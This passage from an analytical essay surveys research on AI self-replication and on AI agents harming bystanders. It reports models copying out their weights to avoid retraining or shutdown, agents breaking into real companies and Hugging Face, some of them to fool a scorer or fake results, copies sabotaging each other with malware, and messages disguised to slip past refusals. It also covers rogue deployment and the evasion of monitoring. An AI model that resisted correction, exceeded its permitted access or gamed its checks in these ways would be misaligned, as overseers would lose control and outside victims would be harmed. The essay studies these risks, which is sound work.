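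A model that succeeds 7% of the time would meet this ten-attempt standard. The standard would be low for an office assistant, but it is sensible for a replicator, which can keep trying after many failures if nobody is looking for it. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

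### Copying on request

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each of 32 models to replicate itself onto another device, without specifying how. A trial succeeded only if a separate copy was running at the end and answering queries. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

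The Fudan models already had access to the target device, so the task was closer to installing complicated software than to spreading like a worm. Success rates depend heavily on what counts as replication. In the benchmark *SOCK* (2025), eight models completed 26 of 40 model-task combinations, but *SOCK* counted copying a file within one machine as a form of self-replication.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, set a harder task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each model had to find a flaw in a website, take control of the machine running it, copy a model's weights onto that machine and get the copy to answer queries. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen models.

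| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4. Most of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only six of them. The websites were easy to break into, each with a single simple flaw and no defences, so the test measured the ability to install models more than the ability to hack.

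Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy the larger Qwen model. The 81% is therefore a rate of copying another model, rather than self-replication in the strict sense. A population founded by Opus 4.6 would have consisted of Qwen models, which succeeded much less often.

The Qwen models copied themselves, and their copies could do the same. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start. Each copy received the same prompt from its predecessor and attacked the next machine, until the researchers ended the experiment after the third copy.

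Such chains were unreliable. In a longer series of runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. The targets differed between steps, so the decline may not mean that the copies had deteriorated. At the third step's rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to produce another, or about 70 counting the many runs in which the model refused.

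### A week on an isolated network

Guan and colleagues released an AI-driven worm on a closed network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. They built the worm around an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and gave it the goal of infecting as many machines as possible. In each of 15 runs, it started on a single machine and had seven days to spread without human help. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4. The chain of copies making copies averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs.

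Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the model had written faulty code. The worm made up for these failures by multiplying, since other copies could attack a machine after one had failed, and each might find a different approach.

New copies appeared at a roughly constant rate at first and then more slowly. An epidemic among susceptible hosts normally speeds up at first, because each new infection can cause more. The network may have been too small for the spread to accelerate, since the machines that were easy to infect soon ran out and each copy had fewer targets left. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how fast such a worm would spread on a network of thousands of machines.

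Every machine also had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. On a real network the worm would have to find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

### What the copies ran on

Running a model usually takes a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which most ordinary computers lack. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run its model on any captured machine with a strong enough GPU. Copies on weaker machines would send their queries there. Only five of the 33 machines had a strong enough GPU, and the rest could only extend the worm's reach.

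In the main experiment, however, the worm didn't run its model on the machines it captured. The researchers had too few GPUs to equip every simulated network, so all the copies used a shared pool of processors outside the networks. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore measures how far the worm spread, but doesn't show whether it could have kept running on captured hardware alone. The researchers tested that separately with real GPUs attached, and in 22 of 32 attempts the worm set up the model on the captured machine and started a new copy there. They acknowledge that a worm starting with one GPU might have spread more slowly, because its copies would have had to queue for the processor.

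Palisade's Qwen copies ran on the machines they had broken into. To run, they needed at least one powerful data-centre GPU, which few servers reachable from the internet have. Palisade thinks finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but it skipped this step in its tests by telling the model where the target was.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether an AI could run on much less powerful hardware. The two Anthropic researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model generated 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) a second, so a plan of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, would take 43 minutes to write. The researchers set up the boxes by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*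 (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, so this part of the study tested whether such hardware could run a model, not whether a model could spread to it by itself.

A second test did involve spreading. GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model, had to install a separate model with 8 billion parameters on eight emulated Android devices, one after another. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices without authentication, so any program on the network could get in, and they call the result an upper bound (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). It is doubtful that the smaller model could have continued spreading alone, since Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small models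 to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

### Whether size and cost keep models from spreading

Rohlf argued in 2024 that replicating AI was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. An AI would need specialised GPUs, storage and memory, and would have to either earn the money for them or break into machines that had them. No model at the time could find and exploit software flaws well enough to break in. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expect that moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic.

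The 2026 tests have made much of the argument about cost out of date. Guan and colleagues' worm needed a single GPU of a type that has sold in the millions, and an attacker who steals computing power pays nothing for it. Renting the chip that ran Palisade's smaller Qwen model would have cost $1 to $2 an hour. The 15 TV boxes cost about $825 in total.

Size still constrains the replication of larger models. The bigger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, and each copy took Palisade's agents 30 to 60 minutes to set up. But companies that handle AI models routinely move files of this size. Palisade also cites an estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, long enough for a replicator to make many copies. Nobody has tested whether a spreading model would go unnoticed. Guan and colleagues deliberately left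 concealment out of their worm, and no one was trying to detect it.

The TV boxes avoid the need for a data centre but are much slower. If setting up one new copy takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning (an invented figure), it would take three days of continuous work at 0.39 tokens a second. Zhou and Freeman likewise project that such a population would take days to double, though nobody has measured this. Starting from one copy, 17 doublings at three days each would produce about 130,000 copies in seven weeks, whereas Slammer reached nearly all its victims in ten minutes.

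Slow spread gives people time to respond, but it may also give them less reason to. A TV box has no administrator, and many owners would never learn that theirs was infected. Zhou and Freeman point out that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off.

A population of AI copies confined to hijacked consumer devices would also have little computing power. Kimwolf, a criminal network of such devices, once included more than 2 million machines, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. According to 华尔街见闻, the Anthropic researchers estimate that this many boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined output of some 40 high-end data-centre chips. Such a population would use too little of the world's computing power to deprive many people of it. Any serious harm would have to come about in another way, such as through what the copies did with the access they had gained.

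A smaller model would run faster. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters at about 13 tokens a second on a cheap home computer that controls his lights. He told it to control only three named devices, but when asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist, it issued the command. Replication is a long process, and mistakes like this would quickly make it fail, so for now the models small enough to run on almost any machine are the least able to copy themselves to another.

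### Adapting to unfamiliar machines

The AI systems in these tests coped with much larger surprises than the wrongly named directory that could stop the Morris worm. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after their AI worm's model had finished training. The worm could look up published descriptions of the flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A replicator that exploits newly published flaws within days would leave people much less time to install patches than the months they had before WannaCry.

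The copies also had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, where the right software and settings vary by machine. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. In another of their tests, described by 华尔街见闻, the success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84% because earlier generations had left notes about the problems they encountered. A pathogen lineage would need mutation and selection to improve this way, and most of its failures would not help the survivors adapt.

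People supplied part of this ability to adapt. Guan and colleagues gave their worm a library of expert guidance and ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model often failed to install a copy without those tools. With them, the worm set up a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. A model that escaped without such support would do worse, at least until it had written its own. The worm rewrote parts of its own code several times after a failed attempt, which is why the researchers kept its containment controls on systems it couldn't reach.

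### Replication that nobody asked for

The success rates given so far all come from tests in which people told the AI to replicate or to install a model elsewhere. Pan and colleagues also report trials in which they gave the system an unrelated task, without telling it to replicate, and let it come across signs that people intended to shut it down. In some of these trials, it copied itself to another device before any shutdown.

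Other researchers have produced similar behaviour by giving models a reason to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put models in charge of a cluster of machines and found that more than half of them tried to replicate when the workload became hard to manage. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus learned from training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without such documents. SecurityWeek reported that conflicting goals led Claude agents to deploy self-replicating malware against one another (*Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*).

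These results show that a model may copy itself when doing so serves another goal, but they are poor evidence of a standing motive to replicate. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its own evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes.

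Whether an AI has its own motive to replicate may matter less than it seems for the comparison with pathogens, since the chytrid fungus has no motive. In Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, the first prompt was copied along with the weights, so one person's instruction was enough to keep every later copy replicating. A motive of the AI's own would matter mainly for how such a chain starts and for what the copies do when people try to stop it.

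A model's refusal could stop the chain of replication, but refusals were unpredictable. The larger Qwen model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step but in none of 114 at the second. People who have a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

### Harm and survival outside the laboratory

None of these tests measured harm to people. They ran on isolated networks or on machines the researchers controlled, where nobody depended on a service a copy might slow down or interrupt. In the Fudan tests, some systems that met an obstacle shut down other programs that conflicted with their own. This was the nearest thing to damage in those tests, and on a hospital's server it might have stopped the appointments system.

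The tests also provide little evidence about harm to the host machines. Saxton's home computer kept controlling the lights while the model ran, although it warmed from 54 to 68 degrees. He had a model four times as large ready to try, but his script blocked it because it would have left too little memory for the computer's normal work. An AI looking for machines would face the same choice between a small model that leaves its host working and a more capable one that may crowd out everything else.

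Nobody tried to remove any copies in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether a population would sustain itself. Guan and colleagues designed their copies to be able to reinfect a machine that someone had cleaned. With no one cleaning the machines, an infection could last until the end of the week, and even a slow replicator could keep adding to its numbers. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to hunt down hostile ones, as white blood cells do in the body. Zhou and Freeman, whose projections are the most alarming of these, write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

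## Observed cases of AI agents harming bystanders and AI personas spreading through people

Unlike the replication tests, several incidents in 2026 affected computers belonging to outside organisations. The AI agents involved were trying to finish tasks people had given them, not to multiply, and the harm came from how they went about those tasks.

### Sealed tests with an open internet connection

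In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude's task in each test was to find a piece of secret text, called a flag, on another machine in a simulated network. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

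In the most damaging case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and broke into it in four runs, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it continued even after it recognised that the company was real.

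Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model had no prior information about this company, but it used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

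After failing to reach its intended target, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The package did both accidental and instrumental harm. It ran on most of the 15 systems without any reported benefit to the model, which had been targeting someone else. When the model received the security company's credentials, it chose to exploit them because they might help with the task. The accidental harm thus became instrumental within a single run, whereas a bacterium that ends up in the wrong host can only use traits it already has.

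Anthropic first attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its ignorance of the victims doesn't fully explain what it did, though it may not have meant to hurt anyone.

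The three incidents occurred across six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. The search covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, so this rate is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack someone. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

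When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The real incidents prove that models can behave this way, but how often they will depends on how often they meet such conditions, which case reports don't measure. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many comparable tasks ended without trouble.

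### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents on isolated virtual computers that could install software from an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in May, an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the server as a message board, and they also found a way to reach the internet through it.

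By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it broke down. This was by-product harm of the kind the Welchia worm caused. It also hurt the agents, because OpenAI's security team, which did not yet understand what the message board was for, wiped it when rebuilding the server. By 8 July, when OpenAI had finished rebuilding the server, agents had set up another one.

The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a hacking test in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

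Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to generate the right answers, but they had read that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The harm was therefore a means to an end, but it achieved nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check.

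The Record reported that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with its public models or datasets. When the company's staff tried to use leading AI models to analyze the attack commands, the models' safety filters blocked them, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. One hesitated because of the harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But during the main phase, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board soon joined in.

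Wijk and colleagues describe some agents volunteering for experiments that could wreck their own runs but would help the others learn how to cheat. Experiments with parasites had left it unclear whether copies of one AI model would restrain one another or do more damage together. In this case, agents built on the same model cooperated, which made the attack possible.

The group grew without any agent copying its weights. OpenAI had launched all the agents, and the board brought them together. Crawley and Tanaka count such recruitment as population growth, since each new member can help to add others. They also show why cooperation could matter for replication. Suppose each successful joint attempt adds two agents per existing member, and a fifth of the members disappear during each attempt. The population grows if more than 10% of attempts succeed. If ten agents working together succeed 5%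 of the time and a hundred succeed 20% of the time, the group of ten shrinks and the group of a hundred grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable. A test that starts with one agent could therefore miss the ability of a larger group to grow.

### Copies of one model in conflict

Copies of a model do not always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program. Behaviour the company had seen in real use inspired the experiment. The researchers assigned each copy a different programming language and did not tell it about the other copies. They ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each of several models.

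The copies soon noticed that something kept undoing their work and assumed it was deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and deployed self-replicating malware, sometimes disguised as another copy's work. Their instructions had led them into a dispute over the program, and they used replication to try to win it.

Outcomes varied greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some, one copy locked out the others before reversing this. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. Copies that agreed to a truce had usually recognised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions. The ability to model other agents can thus help an AI to attack them or to stop fighting them.

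In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents caused harm that seems to have been unintended. They had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, and they had no way to coordinate with each other. They flooded the system with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

| Harm | Did the agents know of the victim? | Did they choose the harmful act? | Did it help them? |
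|---|---|---|---|
| Booby-trapped package on outside computers | No | Yes, but for a different target | Only through one company's credentials |
| Use of that company's credentials | Yes | Yes | It gave them access to more systems |
| Outage of OpenAI's server | Unclear | No sign of it | No, it cost them their message board |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | No, they misjudged the scorer |
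| Sabotage between copies | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Flooded job system | Unclear | No sign of it | No, nearly all requests failed |

The server outage and the flooded job system fit the comparison with pathogens best. In both, the agents overused a resource they needed, so the damage also hindered them. The break-ins did more harm to outsiders, and in those cases the agents mostly chose the harmful act because it seemed useful. In this small set of cases, the worst harm to bystanders came from agents pursuing a goal by harmful means, and a drive to replicate played no part.

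### Whether agents could keep themselves running

Agents that stop running when their test ends can do only limited damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside AI companies could set up a more lasting group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. The report covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

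METR asked what harmful things the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. To help answer this, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment unnoticed, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

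In pathogen terms, the agents might start an infection, but people could probably clear it. METR expected robustness to rise substantially within months, so its finding may already be out of date. The companies also had some influence over the report. They could withdraw without any announcement and redact information about themselves. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

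The attack on Hugging Face happened about four months after METR's assessment period. The agents were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, since OpenAI had started them and many stopped when their runs ended. But their message board ran for days without the security team understanding it, and some agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Companies can therefore overlook a large group of misbehaving agents on their own machines, which is one of the conditions for a lasting rogue deployment.

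### Chatbot personas that people pass on

People were bystanders in all these incidents, but they can also be hosts for something that spreads by getting them to copy it. In 2025 Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners seemed to be promoting a chatbot's personality. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) calls these personalities "Spiral Personas" because they kept returning to spirals, recursion and machine consciousness.

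The typical cases began in April 2025 with people using ChatGPT 4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. These users came to believe that the chatbot had awakened. They posted long statements on its behalf and gradually dropped other interests. Many then published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files that would let a particular persona reappear later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half produced such a persona.

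These personas can pass from a person to a chatbot and on to another person without any model copying its weights. Lopez compares the relationship between persona and user to symbiosis, and calls it parasitic when it harms the user. She judged most cases parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced false beliefs, but found many that were fairly benign. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

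Lopez's survey is good evidence that people spread such personas, but it cannot show how common they are. She found people through their posts, so she would have missed anyone who kept a persona private or became too unwell to post. She had access to few of the conversations. The posts also do not show that the persona caused each user's decline, since she found that mental illness and heavy drug use were among the strongest predictors of who was affected. Some users may have spread a persona willingly, believing they were helping a conscious being.

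### Whether a persona has to spare its user

A persona that needs its user's attention could face the virulence trade-off that AI copies on stolen servers avoid. In an invented example, a mild persona leads its user to recruit one new person every 50 days and keeps the user active for 100 days, so it gains two new users. A more demanding persona recruits twice as fast but exhausts its user after 30 days, so it gains only 1.2 new users on average.

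The mild persona's advantage shrinks if posts keep bringing in people after the user stops posting. If each user's old posts bring in two more people, the total per user rises from 2 to 4 for the mild persona and from 1.2 to 3.2 for the demanding one. The demanding persona then reaches 80% of the mild one's total, up from 60%.

*Persona Parasitology* makes a similar argument about different routes of spread. Personas that depend on a long private relationship should become milder, while those that spread through public posts can do more harm and still spread. Personas that spread by getting text into the training data of future models could be more harmful still, since the user only has to upload the text. If AI systems pass a persona among themselves, harm to people no longer affects its spread.

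The essay also distinguishes the persona from the replicator, which it takes to be the underlying pattern of text and ideas. A persona might be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm the user. Judging a persona by how friendly it seems would then be a mistake, like judging an infection by whether the patient means well.

The evidence for a trade-off in personas is weak. Testing it would require knowing how long users stay active and how many others each one recruits, and Lopez's survey measured neither. Biologists' models give more support to the prediction about material that persists outside a host than to a general link between direct contact and mildness. *Persona Parasitology* acknowledges that a visibly disturbed user might also attract more attention and so spread the persona faster. The paper proposed that if the personas all still looked much alike in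 late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

Some AI agents could spread in a similar form without a devoted user. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) points out that a few text files define an agent built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a computer's tools. Such an agent could replicate by copying those files, which is far easier than moving a large model's weights. The copy would still need access to a model, usually through a company that could cut it off. According to the essay, the harm would probably resemble that of computer viruses, and a threat to human survival is unlikely. Because these agents would not need a user to spread, people would be bystanders again, without the trade-off that protects a persona's user.

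### Ideas that spread between AI agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread among AI agents through ordinary conversation. They used a language model to write messages, kept the ones that spread best, and had the model write variations on them. Some messages promoted a cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy. Others asked agents to do something, such as save an advertisement or delete a user's files.

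In one experiment, the researchers placed an agent carrying such a message among five others working on a coding project. Benign causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The AI supremacy message converted agents running Gemini 3 Flash but none running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Converted agents left their assigned work, and some planned to "purge" those that had not joined.

A second experiment tested longer chains. After two agents met briefly, the researchers erased their conversation, so a message survived only if the receiving agent had written it into its own files. Agents that had saved the message in the file containing their basic instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts. Those that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17%, and often failed because they never brought it up. On average, an agent in the first group would need to meet about two others to infect one, and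 an agent in the second group about six.

Some causes changed as they passed along the chain. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computer systems that the agents ran on, and one about AI supremacy became advice to monitor the agents' surroundings. The altered messages spread just as well. Selection preserved whatever made agents pass a message on, and the harmful content could fade because it did not help the message spread. In other chains, instructions to copy the text word for word preserved the content for many steps.

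Harmful messages were at a disadvantage because agents often refused them. But the search also found messages that avoided refusal by making the harm look useful. The message that led agents to delete files described the deletion as tidying a workspace that a previous user had left in a mess. Agents would probably have refused an openly harmful request, so the message benefited from disguise, as AI copies do when they hide the harm they cause.

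A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and the warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Agents with work to do also spread messages less, usually because they got distracted. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the experiment to an imitation social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention, the same search produced no successful message. Only a hybrid of a message and an ordinary computer virus spread moderately well. The researchers found several attempts to start such a chain on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

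## Would AI replicators evolve, plan, or both?

The self-spreading messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied evolved in the ordinary biological sense. They met the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: they varied, agents passed the variations on, and some versions spread further than others. Copies of an AI would certainly resemble one another, and some would last longer than others, but it is less obvious that they would differ in ways their own copies could inherit.

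### How copies of one model could come to differ

Copying an AI model's weights normally produces an identical file. Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and a few of those mistakes are useful. Computers make far fewer and can check a copy against the original. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), regard most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because some spread more than others but nothing makes them mutate.

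But an AI agent also has parts other than its weights, and these change easily. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, copies inherited notes from earlier generations. Guan and colleagues' worm rewrote some of its own code, and the Claude models in Palisade's tests installed a different model, Qwen, on the machines they took over. A copy with enough computing power could also retrain its weights.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that selection can act on differences in written instructions alone. They ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had slightly different instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for answering. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions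 were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not plan.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit for every token an agent wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average in the first round, would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, average token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy to 10%, and instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" had spread. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

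The researchers had not rewarded wrong answers, but the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working, so selecting for agents that used less compute also produced inaccurate ones. The errors were a by-product, like the extra virulence of the insect-killing bacteria that evolved in broth without insects. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, although the rise was not statistically significant, so rewording the instructions did not by itself cause the fall to 10%. But the researchers did all the copying themselves and used one model and one kind of task. Their experiment shows that agents with identical weights can evolve, but not whether escaped copies would vary enough to do so.

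### Whether selection would make AI harmful

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that competition will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do, because companies and armed forces will keep copying whichever AI agents work best. He also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably have little regard for people. For example, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, and will generally perform worse. Change could be fast, because it depends on the number of generations, and an AI generation could last minutes or less.

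Boudry and Friederich dispute the second premise. Natural selection made many wild animals selfish, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became docile. Other people bred dogs to fight, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Competition doesn't always erode safety either. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

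This reply works only for traits that people can see when they select. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but nothing in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market depended on whether the answers were right. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. AI under human control could similarly become more harmful without anyone wanting it to, if people can't easily notice the harm when they decide which system to copy.

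According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), quotes their reasons for worrying about both. AI breeders will select for intelligence, which narrows the gap that lets people stay in control. In an ecosystem, attempts to remove AI would act like antibiotics and, unless they worked perfectly, would leave behind the copies best at evading them.

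Müller and colleagues also point out that developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, so they could miss rare but catastrophic failures. They say less about how AI would get from the breeder's control to an evolving ecosystem. They cite tests in which AI replicated itself, but acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Escaped copies that hardly varied would not evolve much.

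Boudry replies that chess programs overtook the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face could act on the internet. Boudry agrees that AI copying itself without supervision, which he calls "feral", would be dangerous, and he would support a ban on releasing it. If it happened anyway, he expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. In *What Does AI Want?*, he supports this by noting that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal. These precedents offer people little reassurance because people would not be the AI's hosts. Biologists also no longer expect diseases in general to become mild.

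Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no interests of its own, because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is true of a chatbot whose developer decides what to train next, but it would not be true of an agent that had to fool an administrator to copy itself to its next machine.

Even then, selection would begin with a system that people had shaped. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals people bred. Copies of a model trained to refuse harmful requests would likewise keep that training until something changed it.

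### When a population of copies grows

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. Crawley and Tanaka provide one for growth, though not for evolution. Here *q* is again the chance that a copy's attempt to add more succeeds, κ the average number it then adds, and μ the share of copies lost in the meantime. If an attempt takes a time τ, the population's growth rate is

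(κ*q* − μ) / τ

and it grows when *q* is above μ/κ. If κ is 2 and μ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. At *q* = 0.08, the growth rate is 0.06 per interval, and the population doubles in about 11.6 intervals (ln 2 divided by 0.06). At *q* = 0.04, it halves in about 35. The size of the population makes no difference, because twice as many copies gain twice as many new ones and suffer twice as many losses.

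The number of copies does matter if they cooperate. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when animals do better in larger populations. The effect is strong if populations below some critical size shrink and those above it grow. This critical size is a number of replicators, whereas the threshold that ends many epidemics is a density of hosts.

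To see how AI could have such a critical size, Crawley and Tanaka let all *N* copies in a population work together on one attempt. Suppose a test finds that a group of *N*₀ copies succeeds with probability *p*₀. They assume that the probability of failure falls as the group grows:

1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much the copies gain from working together. When an attempt succeeds, the population gains κ copies per member, so it grows once *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ. The critical size is

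*N*crit = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

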